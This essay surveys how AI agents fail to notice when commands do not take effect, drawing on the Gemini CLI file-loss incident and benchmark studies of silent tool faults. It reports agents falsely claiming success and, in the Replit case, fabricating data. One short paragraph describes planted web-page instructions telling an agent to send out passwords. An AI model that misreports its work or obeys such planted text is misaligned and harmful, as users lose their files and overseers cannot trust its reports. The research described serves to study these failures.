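# Training AI agents to notice when the world does not reflect the actions they took

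## How a command and its result can come apart

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by giving commands to other software. It might edit files, query a database, fill in a web form or change a server's settings. The model's only information about a command's effect is the text or screenshot that the other software returns, which can be wrong, incomplete or out of date. Some commands fail without an error message. Others work, but another user reverses them a minute later. Agents often carry on as if the change were in place, so later steps rely on something that isn't there. Developers would like agents to notice these mismatches without doubting every result. How far training can achieve this depends on the kind of mismatch and how much of it the agent can see.

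### The agent loop

Most current agents work in the same loop. The model receives a task in text and writes a tool call, a short structured request such as one to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model cannot run anything itself, so a surrounding program, the harness, runs the command and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call, and continues until it writes a closing message to the user. The transcript is the growing text of instructions, tool calls and observations. The environment is everything a command can read or change, including files, databases, web pages and other people's inboxes.

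An agent can receive little information about what its command did. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent, and Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* lists what its harness returns after a shell command: mainly the command itself, the directory, the program's ordinary output and error output, and the exit code, which is by convention zero when the program finished without error. If the agent asked for a new folder, none of these items shows whether the folder now exists, so the agent has to run a second command to check.

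*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that share one environment, also points out that an agent can see or change the world only through tool calls, and that its transcript only grows. As a result, a value the agent has read stays in the transcript unchanged, and the agent keeps reasoning from it after the real value has changed, until it reads the value again or someone tells it about the change.

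Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the output its developers want. For an agent, these are usually transcripts of tasks done well, which the model learns to reproduce piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward is computed from the transcript alone, any false report in the transcript carries over into the reward. Computing the reward from the final state of the environment avoids this problem.

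Some notation keeps the parts of a single step separate:

- *c* is the command the agent issues.
- *a* is the executed action, meaning what the environment actually carried out.
- *s* and *s′* are the state of the environment before and after.
- *o* is the observation.
- *h* is the agent's own record, the transcript of earlier commands and observations from which it chooses its next step.

When all goes well, *a* is the action specified in *c*, it turns *s* into the intended *s′*, *o* accurately describes *s′*, and *h* preserves *c* and *o* unchanged. The agent has only *c*, *o* and *h*, and has to infer *a*, *s* and *s′*.

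A mismatch is a difference between what a command should have done and what happened in the world, whether or not the agent can see it. A command should also report accurately what it did, so a false error message after a successful change is a mismatch too. A command that only reads leaves the state unchanged (*s′* = *s*), so its report is its only effect. A fault is loud if it comes with an explicit error message, and silent if the result looks normal and carries no error signal.

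### The Gemini CLI incident

A small accident in July 2025 shows how one unnoticed mismatch can lead to worse ones. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager with no developer background, was trying out Gemini CLI on a folder of experiments on a Windows computer. *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, dates the event to 21 July.

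Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied, correctly, that it could not rename the folder it was in, and proposed to create the new folder and then move the files. It issued *mkdir*, the command that creates a folder. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which follows Gupta's own write-up, the folder was never created and the agent did not notice.

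The agent then issued the *move* commands. According to Gupta, Windows treats a move to a nonexistent destination as a rename. The first file was therefore renamed "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last. In *Remediation*, an essay written after reading the transcript, the engineer Jack Vanlightly reports that the agent then listed the source folder, saw no files there, and declared that stage complete. Gupta looked for the new folder, found nothing, and asked the agent to reverse its steps. It tried to retrieve the files from the folder that had never existed, and ended with a long apology.

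WinBuzzer relays Gupta's diagnosis that a "read-after-write" check was missing, meaning a look at what one has just written. The general term is an effect check, a separate look at the state of the world to see whether a command had its intended effect. Vanlightly's detail complicates the diagnosis slightly, because the agent did run a check, but it listed the source folder instead of the destination. The source folder is empty after either a successful or a destructive move, whereas listing the destination would have shown which had occurred.

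The first command left *s′* equal to *s*, but *h* described a world with a new folder. The later moves would have been harmless if that folder had existed, but without it they destroyed nearly everything, assuming Gupta is right about Windows.

Gupta's explanation is less certain than most retellings suggest. The account of the cause comes from Gupta and the model themselves. Vanlightly and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* both describe Gupta's original post as deleted. The AI Incident Database still points to an issue Gupta filed on the code-hosting site GitHub and to a "purported" record of the full session, and its summary uses "reportedly" and "allegedly". The claim that *mkdir* "likely failed silently" comes from the agent's apology, which Slashdot reproduces from press coverage, and is a guess the model produced after the files were gone. Gupta warned readers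 that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had written the technical analysis with the help of AI. A copy of the Hacker News discussion on the site frontpage includes this warning.

The programmers in that discussion raised several objections to Gupta's explanation that the files had overwritten one another. One objected that when *move* is given many files and a single destination file name, Windows aborts the command with an error instead of overwriting them one by one. Another pointed out that overwriting would have left a file with the new folder's name, but the session's output shows no such file. A third suspected that the sandbox, which confines the agent to its project folder, had interfered, since the new folder was to be just outside the project folder. Microsoft's documentation for *move* does not describe the rename-and-overwrite behaviour that Gupta attributed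 to it. According to the documentation, the command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file, unless it runs from a batch script, which an agent's harness might well use.

This dispute matters for training because the right fix depends on whether the model received an error from *mkdir*. Gemini CLI's harness is supposed to return the exit code and any error text. If it passed on an error, the model had the evidence in its transcript and ignored it, which better training could plausibly fix. If the error was lost before it reached the model, the fix lies in the harness or in a habit of checking results even when nothing looks wrong. The published accounts do not settle which happened. In every account, though, the agent moved files that had no backup to a destination it had never checked.

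### Seven kinds of mismatch

Each link in the chain from *c* to *h* can break, and some can break in more than one way.

- *Not executed.* The harness or the operating system refuses the command, so there is no *a* and nothing changes. In *Cursor fails to use mv*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the agent's attempts to move files failed because of the editor's sandbox.
- *Executed differently.* Something between the agent and the environment alters the command, or runs it somewhere other than the agent had in mind. According to Google, Gemini CLI runs a shell command in the project's top folder unless the tool call names another. An agent that takes itself to be in a subfolder and deletes "temp" will delete the wrong "temp".
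- *Executed but reported as failed.* A payment goes through, the confirmation gets lost, and the agent sees a timeout. A harness can also produce this by itself. atloop, a small agent harness, judges success by the error output and disregards the exit code, on the ground that many commands return zero despite errors. That rule catches some silent faults, but a program that succeeds and prints a warning to its error output now risks counting as a failure. The damage comes with the retry. As Lyu and colleagues note, repeating a command that sets a value is harmless, while repeating one that creates an entry leaves two entries, which is a good reason to look before trying again.
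- *Reported as done but without effect.* A server acknowledges a new setting and never applies it. The Gemini model's explanation of the failed *mkdir* would put that fault here. Close by are commands that come back with no report at all: _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, complained that the Undo button in another Google coding tool gave neither a result nor an error. A reply on the forum could not reproduce the problem.
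- *Undone or overwritten by another agent.* One agent corrects a function. A second agent, still holding the old version of the file, saves its own copy on top. The first agent's observation was true when it arrived and is false now.
- *Misreported by the observation.* The state is as it should be and the report on it is wrong, or leaves out something the agent needs. A screenshot that the harness takes before a page has reloaded will show the old value.
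- *An edited record.* Someone alters the transcript itself, so that *h* no longer matches what the agent issued and saw. They might delete a command, or insert a prefill, which is text placed in the model's own turn that the model did not generate. Whether models can tell is a question of its own.

These categories overlap somewhat. A false report of failure is technically a misreport, but it has its own entry because it can lead an agent to repeat a command that already worked.

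### One missing file, many explanations

These distinctions matter partly because an agent usually cannot tell from the observation which kind of mismatch has occurred. Suppose an agent's transcript shows a command to write *summary.txt* and an exit code of zero, but the file is missing when the agent lists the folder. The write may never have run, and the harness may have returned a stale success code. The file may have been written to a different folder, or another agent may have moved or deleted it. Someone may also have edited the transcript to include a command the agent never issued.

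The file can also be there while the listing is wrong. *CLI*, a bug report on the forum of the note-taking program Obsidian, describes such a case. A user created a folder outside the program and immediately moved a note into it with Obsidian's own command. The command printed "Moved:" and exited with code zero, but the note was then missing from the program's file list and search until the user reloaded.

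Bayes' rule shows why the agent can't identify the kind of mismatch from the listing alone. Let *k* stand for the kind of mismatch and *o* for the observation. The probability of *k* given *o* is proportional to P(*o* | *k*) × P(*k*), where P(*o* | *k*) is how likely that kind of mismatch is to produce the observation and P(*k*) is how common it was to begin with. All the explanations above make a listing without *summary.txt* roughly equally likely, so P(*o* | *k*) is about the same for each, and the agent can rank them only by how common it already believed they were. It has good evidence that something is wrong but almost none about what. To learn more, it needs a second check whose result would differ between the explanations, such as printing the current directory, reading the disk without going through the application, or consulting the version history.

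The right response also depends on why the file is missing. Writing it again is correct if the first write never ran, but achieves nothing if a sandbox is blocking the write, and leaves a stray duplicate if the first copy went to another folder. If a colleague removed the file on purpose, writing it again reverses a decision the agent had no authority to reverse. Noticing (treating a result as a problem), diagnosing the cause, and recovering are therefore separate tasks. The Gemini agent eventually noticed, but its diagnosis may well have been wrong, and it recovered nothing.

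### False claims, misreadings and planted instructions

An agent may claim an action it never issued, such as telling the user that all tests passed when the transcript contains no command that ran them. To the user, this can look like a mismatch between a command and its result, but it is a different failure because there was no command. WinBuzzer reports a similar case from the same month, in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and, by Lemkin's account, also fabricated data and gave a false account of its tests. Comparing the agent's closing message with the transcript is enough to expose a false claim, but detecting a mismatch requires checking the environment, since the transcript may be consistent and still wrong.

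An agent can also misread an observation that is accurate and complete. A harness engineer can do little about such errors of interpretation.

Instructions hidden in tool output are a third related problem. For example, an attacker puts a sentence on a web page telling any agent that reads it to send the user's passwords somewhere, and the agent's tool fetches the page. The tool reports the page's contents accurately, but the agent treats the sentence as an order from its user. Checking the effects of its actions would not help the agent avoid this mistake, and an agent that had learned to ignore every planted instruction might still fail to notice that a folder does not exist.

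### Silent faults in real tool chains

There are usually two layers of software between an agent and a tool such as a database of genetic variants. The first is the database's API, an interface for other programs, which often exposes less than the website that humans use. The second is a wrapper that adapts the API to the agent's format and may leave out more. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited such chains in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs adapted for agents.

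They define a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise not good enough for the task, without anyone telling the agent or the user. Their example is an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". Most of their cases are commands that read, so in the terms used above they are observations that give a wrong picture of the state, or queries that ran differently from how the agent intended.

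In the audit, a language model first compared documentation, interfaces and bug reports to find places where the layers disagree. Each suspected failure became a concrete request to an agent, worded to avoid hinting that anything might be wrong. The auditors tried four more requests aimed at the same fault if the first run failed, and two more if it didn't. Two authors then checked 198 test cases by hand, covering 15 underlying resources, and confirmed 91 failures.

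They also traced each failure to one of seven sources: the resource itself, a function wholly missing from the API, a function partly missing from the API, the same two gaps in the wrapper, output the agent cannot use, and output the agent misinterprets. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper, together about 85 per cent. The most common defect, with 38 occurrences, was missing data or fields.

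ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, marks which laboratories' submissions count towards the overall classification of a variant. The wrapper discards this mark, so an agent reading its output cannot tell which submissions count. The API of AMPSphere, a catalogue of antimicrobial peptides, leaves out the predicted activity of each peptide, although the website shows it. The agent also misread some information it did have. For example, a program for finding active regions of the genome reports a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 20 means a Q of 0.01. The agent saw this score but explained it as a general confidence score.

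All 198 test cases began as suspected failures, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for scientific tools, and Singh and colleagues warn against taking the proportion as typical. The agent also ran on a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might well have made fewer errors of interpretation. But I think the upstream faults would affect any model, because even the best one can't read a field that the wrapper has thrown away.

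That limits how much better noticing could help here. A result of exactly 1,000 records is a hint that might lead an attentive agent to ask whether there are more, but a missing column leaves no trace in the output, and only someone who knows from the documentation that it should be there could notice its absence. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent generally told the user about obvious faults, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention possible truncation. They use the term "silent amplification" for the way a small limitation becomes a more serious error by the time it reaches the user. For example, a cap on the number of results is a minor limitation in an API, but it leads to a false statement when the agent presents the capped list as complete.

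### Agents that overwrite each other

In the ToolUniverse cases, the environment does not change, but the report on it is faulty. When several agents work in the same environment, the outcome can be wrong even if every report is accurate.

The simplest case is when one agent overwrites another's work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 agents worked in parallel on one codebase to write a compiler. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026), a summary of that post, the work went smoothly while there were many unrelated bugs to fix. When the agents turned to compiling the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini split up the problem by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and the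 new one only a random few, which made it possible to narrow down which files were causing trouble.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a subtler case, second by second, on a live cluster running Kubernetes, a system for running many services across a group of machines. A faulty update had left several services running a bad image, the packaged program that a service runs. Agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that later receives a small share of live traffic, for one of these services, *geo*. B's instructions were to copy whatever image *geo* was running.

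A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds B read *geo*'s image, which was still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from it. At 8.2 seconds A repaired its three services. Both agents reported success, but the canary still used the bad image. It had no copies running yet, so nothing would raise an alarm before the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, the canary would have ended up with a good image in either order, because B would have copied the repaired image or A would have found the canary and repaired it as a fourth service.

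The problem was that B's earlier reading was out of date. Neither agent overwrote the other's work, since A changed existing services and B only created a new one, so the common precaution of giving each agent its own files to edit would not have helped.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would not have acted differently, because every step was correct when it ran. This seems too strong. By their own account, A's closing check listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside its task. A could have run one more command to investigate it, and B could have reread *geo*'s image before reporting success.

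The experiment measured the problem using ten pairs of tasks, five from simulated office work and five from cluster repair, each designed to make the two agents interfere with each other. Every pair was run ten times under each method of coordination. With no coordination, 13 per cent of runs ended in a state that could have resulted from doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. Because the tasks were chosen for conflict, this figure should not be applied to agents in general.

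Standard methods from database engineering restored most of the correctness, but with little or no speedup over running the agents in turn. Locks, which make one agent wait while another holds an object, led to 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the pair finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they took turns. Letting both agents run and restarting whichever one hit a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

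Lyu and colleagues' own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide whether its plan still holds. It also sets the agents' order in advance and can undo writes that land out of order. The system came within about 5 per cent of the correctness of running the agents one after another, at 1.4 times the speed. In the canary case, B received the notice, read the image again and corrected the one affected setting, 6.4 seconds after A's change.

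The agents in these trials ran on an inexpensive model and misjudged a notice's relevance in only five of a hundred runs. When a notice identified the changed object and gave its new value, they mostly responded correctly. Without a notice, the same model usually left the wrong state in place and reported success.

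## How often agents notice faulty tools

An agent that meets a mismatch has to do four things: notice that something is wrong, change its plan, recover the task so that the environment ends up as the user wanted, and report truthfully, especially if recovery failed. It can fail at one of these and still manage the next. For example, an agent that automatically resends every failed request may recover a task without noticing anything wrong. An agent may also remark that a figure looks suspicious and then give it to the user anyway. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers use fault injection, where they make a tool fail on purpose at a chosen point and record what the agent does next.

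Across the studies so far, agents notice most faults that produce a visible error but miss a large share of those that don't. The strongest models of autumn 2026 recover from some failed writes with hardly any loss. But researchers have rarely tested writes that the tool accepts, reports as done and then discards, which are the clearest case of the world not reflecting an agent's action.

### A broken calculator

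In an early study, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's output. They corrupted the calculator's answer by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign, and included no error message.

The models could solve many of these problems unaided, but when given the broken calculator they tended to copy its answer, sometimes with an invented justification. Their accuracy was up to 47 per cent lower than with no tool. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, however, maintained their accuracy when the only error was a flipped sign.

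A one-line disclaimer that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46 to 81 per cent when the model was asked to reason step by step, but Gemini 1.5's only from 93 to 95 per cent.

A calculator is an easy test because the model can work out the right answer itself and has only one result to judge. An agent booking a trip has to keep track of a plan and usually can't work out what the airline's database should have returned.

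### Loud and silent faults in longer tasks

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately in longer tasks of this kind. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments (a file system, a trading account, a travel agency and others) run as real code and keep their state between calls. The paper tested three pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it answers, and an ordinary "instruct" model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

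Each model attempted each task twice under five conditions. In the clean condition everything worked. In the others, one fault fired once, usually early in the run:

- a call timed out with an error;
- a tool disappeared, and the agent got a message that it was unavailable;
- a tool rejected a call because of an unknown argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter;
- a call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with one item missing.

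A second set of runs, which tested a prompt, brought the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded the trials in which the agent never called the faulty tool and analysed the remaining 1,694.

An agent counted as noticing if it treated a tool's result as a problem. A language model judged this from one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, without being told whether there had been a fault. Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from agents that saw an anomaly and explained it away, but the judge and a human coder agreed too poorly on that distinction. On the simpler yes-or-no question, they agreed in 85.9 per cent of 92 trials, a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

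A run counted as recovered if it ended in exactly the same state as a clean run by the same model. The baseline for recovery is 63.3 per cent, which is how often two clean runs matched, since agents behave differently from one run to the next.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | End state matched a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, with error | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool, with error | 91.2% | 39.9% |
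| Renamed parameter, with error | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value, no error | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents noticed the three loud faults, those that produce an error message, 91.3 per cent of the time. The three rates are almost identical even though the faults call for quite different responses, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message. When there was no error message, they noticed faults 32.5 percentage points less often.

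The 26.8 per cent is a false alarm rate, because it comes from clean runs in which the call had succeeded. Some of it may be error by the judge. The rate matters a good deal for how useful an agent's warnings are, which is calculated later using base rates.

Reasoning models did not do better overall than their instruct siblings. Across 450 matched pairs, they noticed faulty tools 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and their recovery was statistically indistinguishable. The difference in noticing was largest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and was small and statistically unreliable for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, so the calls never ran.

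Kraishan's coding method may explain part of this, because it counted an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it as not noticing. A reasoning model that spotted the problem in its private reasoning and then tried something else would probably have been scored as replanning without noticing, which is the pattern in the data. The result is good evidence that reasoning models said less about faults, but weaker evidence that they noticed fewer of them.

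Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. That ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models. Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6 per cent of trials where they noticed and 55.7 per cent where they didn't, but this comparison is misleading because wrong values were both the hardest fault to notice and one of the least damaging to the end state.

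In the second set of runs, the two Claude models got an extra instruction to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The rate at which they noticed wrong values went from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. This tested only one wording on one model family, so other prompts may work.

These figures have two limits as evidence about actions that fail. First, the silent fault changed only the value the agent read and left the environment exactly as a successful call would have, so agents faced misreported observations rather than commands that had no effect. This also explains why the fault barely changed the end states, even though agents missed it 41 per cent of the time. Second, none of the models was among the strongest of late 2026.

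Agents should not be expected to catch every silent fault, because some corrupted values contradict nothing the agent can see or already knows. A fuel level higher than the tank can hold is easier to detect if the agent knows the tank's capacity. *SSCBench* (2026), a paper on how to interpret fault-injection tests, notes that later tool calls may or may not show the agent evidence against the injected error. Two runs can therefore contain the same fault and end in the same way even though only one of the agents had a chance to catch it.

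### Changing plan and recovering

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about recovery. It introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that draw on 270 simulated tools. Every task comes with a full list of the valid routes to its goal, so the scoring can tell a sensible change of plan from aimless trying. Faults are either explicit, with a visible error, or implicit, with wrong output but no visible error, such as a negative stock count. Each kind can be transient, affecting only the first call to a tool, or permanent, affecting every call. Each task has a clean version and one version for each of the four fault combinations, which gives 2,000 test cases. Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

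The recovery rate is how often agents responded validly when they encountered the fault. A valid response was to retry after a transient fault, and to find another route around a permanent one or stop if there was none. Even with a prompt that warned of tool failures, agents recovered from 81 per cent of explicit transient faults but only about 28 per cent of implicit transient ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38 and about 18 per cent. Averaged over both kinds, recovery was 37.15 percentage points lower when the fault was implicit.

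The figures for transient faults are more informative, because one retry fixes such a fault whether or not it came with an error message. The 54-point gap must therefore come largely from agents that saw no reason to retry.

The warning in the prompt did help here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of clean tasks but only 5.75 per cent of those with an implicit transient fault, and the warning raised the latter figure to 27.75 per cent. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate on the faulty tasks from 6.75 to 43.25 per cent, but did not improve MiniMax-M2.7's. The difference from Kraishan's null result may be due to wording, since this prompt included an explicit statement that tools could fail and ways to recover, whereas Kraishan's contained only a request for a brief check. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with a fault, however, so they did not test whether it would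 also make agents distrust working tools.

Across six open-weight models of different sizes, success on clean tasks rose by 17.85 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), while the recovery rate rose by 4.88, a ratio of about 3.66 to 1. The models came from several developers and differ in much besides size, so the ratio is only a rough guide. It still suggests that developers shouldn't count on larger models alone to fix the problem.

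*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same weakness by replaying agents' runs and changing a single response in each. Five agent configurations passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. All five did worst on silent data faults, where the best passed 29 of 40. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labeled with the year. Three of the five presented it as current. Automatic retries fixed timeouts for the weakest agent but did almost nothing for stale data, because a retry returns the same figure.

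A robotics experiment shows why success rates are a poor measure of noticing. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, had OpenAI's o1 model direct a robot arm to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which some parts block others. o1 misjudged the effect of its move in about 5 per cent of steps, even when it received an exact written description of the box after every move. In a simulated version with GPT-4o, they reversed the reported outcome of some moves at random. The model solved 23.3 per cent of puzzles with accurate reports and nearly three times as many when 40 per cent of the reports were false. Zenkri and Brock link the gain to fewer repetitive loops, since a false report can make the model abandon a sequence it keeps repeating. The samples were small (10 robot trials per condition, 30 simulated ones per noise level) and both models are old, but an agent that solves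 more puzzles when some reports are false is clearly not succeeding by interpreting them well.

### What agents tell the user

An agent can notice a fault and still give the user the faulty result. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulted runs, the server mishandled the query, for instance by ignoring a condition, and returned a success code with a plausible but wrong number. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0 per cent of these runs, and three recent OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna) did so in 70.2 per cent.

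Those rates are unsurprising because nothing in the response reveals the fault. An agent could detect it only by sending more queries and checking that the counts add up. Dip and colleagues therefore had software send those queries and a second model judge the results. The second model flagged 82.4 per cent of the faulted runs. The open-weight agents received its verdict as advice but still reported the flagged count in 77.4 per cent of the flagged runs.

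When the software attached a plain warning instead, the agents often noticed it but still answered wrongly. Their average stated confidence fell to 0.43, compared with 1.00 on clean runs, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A short addition to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent, although the result ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across models. The same permission without a warning changed almost nothing, so the agents needed both evidence of a fault and permission to leave the question unanswered.

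Agents also make false reports after explicit tool failures, though less often. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) describes a test in which six models received the same record of a visibly failed tool call and wrote replies to the user under three sets of instructions. Human annotators read all 3,600 replies. Under the baseline instructions, 22.8 per cent of replies made an unsupported claim of success. An added instruction to be open about failures lowered the rate to 9.3 per cent, and structured rules about evidence lowered it to 0.8 per cent. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), by contrast, agents that are told of a failure report it honestly, and they invent values mainly when nothing in their input states that a failure occurred. An explicit signal helps in both papers, but they differ on how reliably it does so.

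False claims of success are common even without injected faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports rates from 13 to 89 per cent depending on the model. In one example, an agent told a customer that a return request had been submitted when no return existed.

### Failed writes and the strongest models

Most of the faults described so far affected what an agent read. Two studies from September 2026 tested how recent models handle writes, and both checked the actual state of the environment afterwards.

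Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, ran 16 models on tasks in a simulated set of nine apps. In one condition, the agent's write returned a server error that did not show whether the write had gone through. The agent could see that something had gone wrong, but not whether it should send the write again. The right response is to check whether the first write went through before retrying.

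The fault barely changed the strongest models' pass rates. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 96.2 per cent of tasks with the fault and 96.6 per cent without it, and GPT-6 Astra passed 91.0 per cent with it and 90.8 per cent without it. Pass rates fell more for slightly weaker models, from 92.5 to 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 83.1 to 64.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. The average across all 16 models fell from 69.5 to 56.6 per cent.

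Agents mishandled the fault in up to 49.7 per cent of runs, by repeating a write that had gone through or by failing to repeat one that hadn't. The pass rate fell by much less because in about half of the mishandled runs the agent retried without checking whether the first write had worked, and the app rejected the duplicate. In 41.3 per cent of the mishandled runs, the write took effect twice. Overclaiming, which includes reporting success on an unfinished task, rose from 27.4 to 39.8 per cent of runs.

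*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models for duplicate actions over 25,930 episodes, using six simulated services and a ledger that recorded every actual effect. The models were told to perform each action exactly once. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, frontier models checked before retrying and produced duplicates in 0.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 18 per cent for weaker models.

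Checking before resending stops working when the original request is still in transit. In that condition the same frontier models created duplicates in 56 per cent of episodes, and Li proves that no amount of checking can rule duplicates out. Suppose a request times out, and the agent always completes the task within some time *T* if the request was lost. It must then resend before *T* has passed. Now suppose the request was only delayed and takes effect later than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the delay before a new effect shows up in a reading. Everything the agent can read before resending is the same as if the request had been lost, so it resends and the action happens twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in transit. Otherwise the service itself has to recognise and discard repeats.

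One of Li's conditions is a true silent fault on a write, in which the service reports success but the network has delivered the request twice. Frontier models ended up with duplicates in 74 per cent of these episodes. An agent can prevent the duplicate only in advance, by attaching a key to the request that lets the service recognise a repeat, and most of the writes in the test did not accept one. The figure therefore does not measure noticing, especially as Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it. The agents' closing reports are better evidence of noticing. Across all models and faults, agents declared the task completed in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect.

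### Writes that report success and do nothing

Few tests cover the opposite case, in which a write returns success but has no effect. Li's twelve kinds of fault do not include it. Dip and colleagues list ignored updates among the silent failures their method could catch by reading the value back after writing it, but they did not test this case.

Such faults occur in real systems. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that language-model agents operate through a software interface. The interface reports success as soon as the control program accepts a command, before anything has happened. It accepted one wrongly formatted command and discarded it without logging anything, so a power supply appeared to the caller to be on when it was off.

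The closest thing to a systematic test is *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers command-line programs that ask the user for confirmation before acting. When no terminal is attached, seven of the eight agent harnesses it examined close the input that would carry the answer. The program then falls back on its default, which is often to do nothing, and may still exit with code zero. Of 156 such commands tested with the input closed, 18 returned zero without doing what they had been asked. For example, *rm -i*, which asks before deleting each file, left the files in place.

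They then built pairs of tasks that differed only in whether a crucial command prompted for input, and ran 15 of the pairs on five open-weight models. In 225 runs where the command prompted for input but input was closed, the agents finished the task 153 times and falsely claimed success 34 times (15 per cent). This figure doesn't measure how often agents miss silent failures, because the program skipped its action in only seven of the 15 tasks. In the other eight, it failed, hung, or went ahead with something forbidden. The models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, were also much less capable than those of late 2026.

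*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a real installation of GitLab, a platform for managing code. The agents had to create an issue, write a report and verify the result before finishing. One of the faults made the verification tool return a forged result without checking anything. GPT-4o mini met all the requirements in 22 of 24 clean runs but in only 1 of 24 with the forged result, although the issue and report were correct every time. GPT-4.1 dropped from 18 to 9. The harness had access to information showing that no check had run. When it gave the agent another turn with a neutral reminder, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 23 of 24 runs. The model could evidently carry out the check, but nothing in the forged result prompted it to try again.

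Later experiments by Gupta included requests that were never sent and writes whose confirmation was lost. GPT-4o mini completed 5 of 12 unsent-request cases, and 10 of 12 when it was also told what had been executed and advised on the next step. Without that help, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case that has a result. This is the most encouraging evidence on dropped writes so far, but the conditions were favourable. The instructions told the agents to verify the final state, and the harness handled some of the recovery automatically, so the experiments do not show how often these models would have checked on their own.

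## Why agents accept results they should question

In the GitLab tests, GPT-4o mini could redo a check that the tool had faked, but it rarely did so until the harness prompted it. Lapses like this could have several causes. Agents may react to error messages but pay little attention to what a result contains, or they may read the contents but accept anything plausible. They may have been trained mostly with tools that work, or have learned routines for particular tools that they follow instead of inspecting their environment. They may also be inclined to declare a task complete.

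There is good evidence that agents accept plausible data without checking it and are too quick to say a task is complete. Explanations that attribute this to training are still mostly conjecture, because few experiments have tested them.

### Error messages or content

Errors in the clean runs support Kraishan's reading that agents respond mainly to error messages. The simulated environments sometimes produced errors of their own, such as a refused login, and agents treated 90 per cent of those as problems too. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to spot a wrong value it has to compare it with something, such as an earlier list that had one more item.

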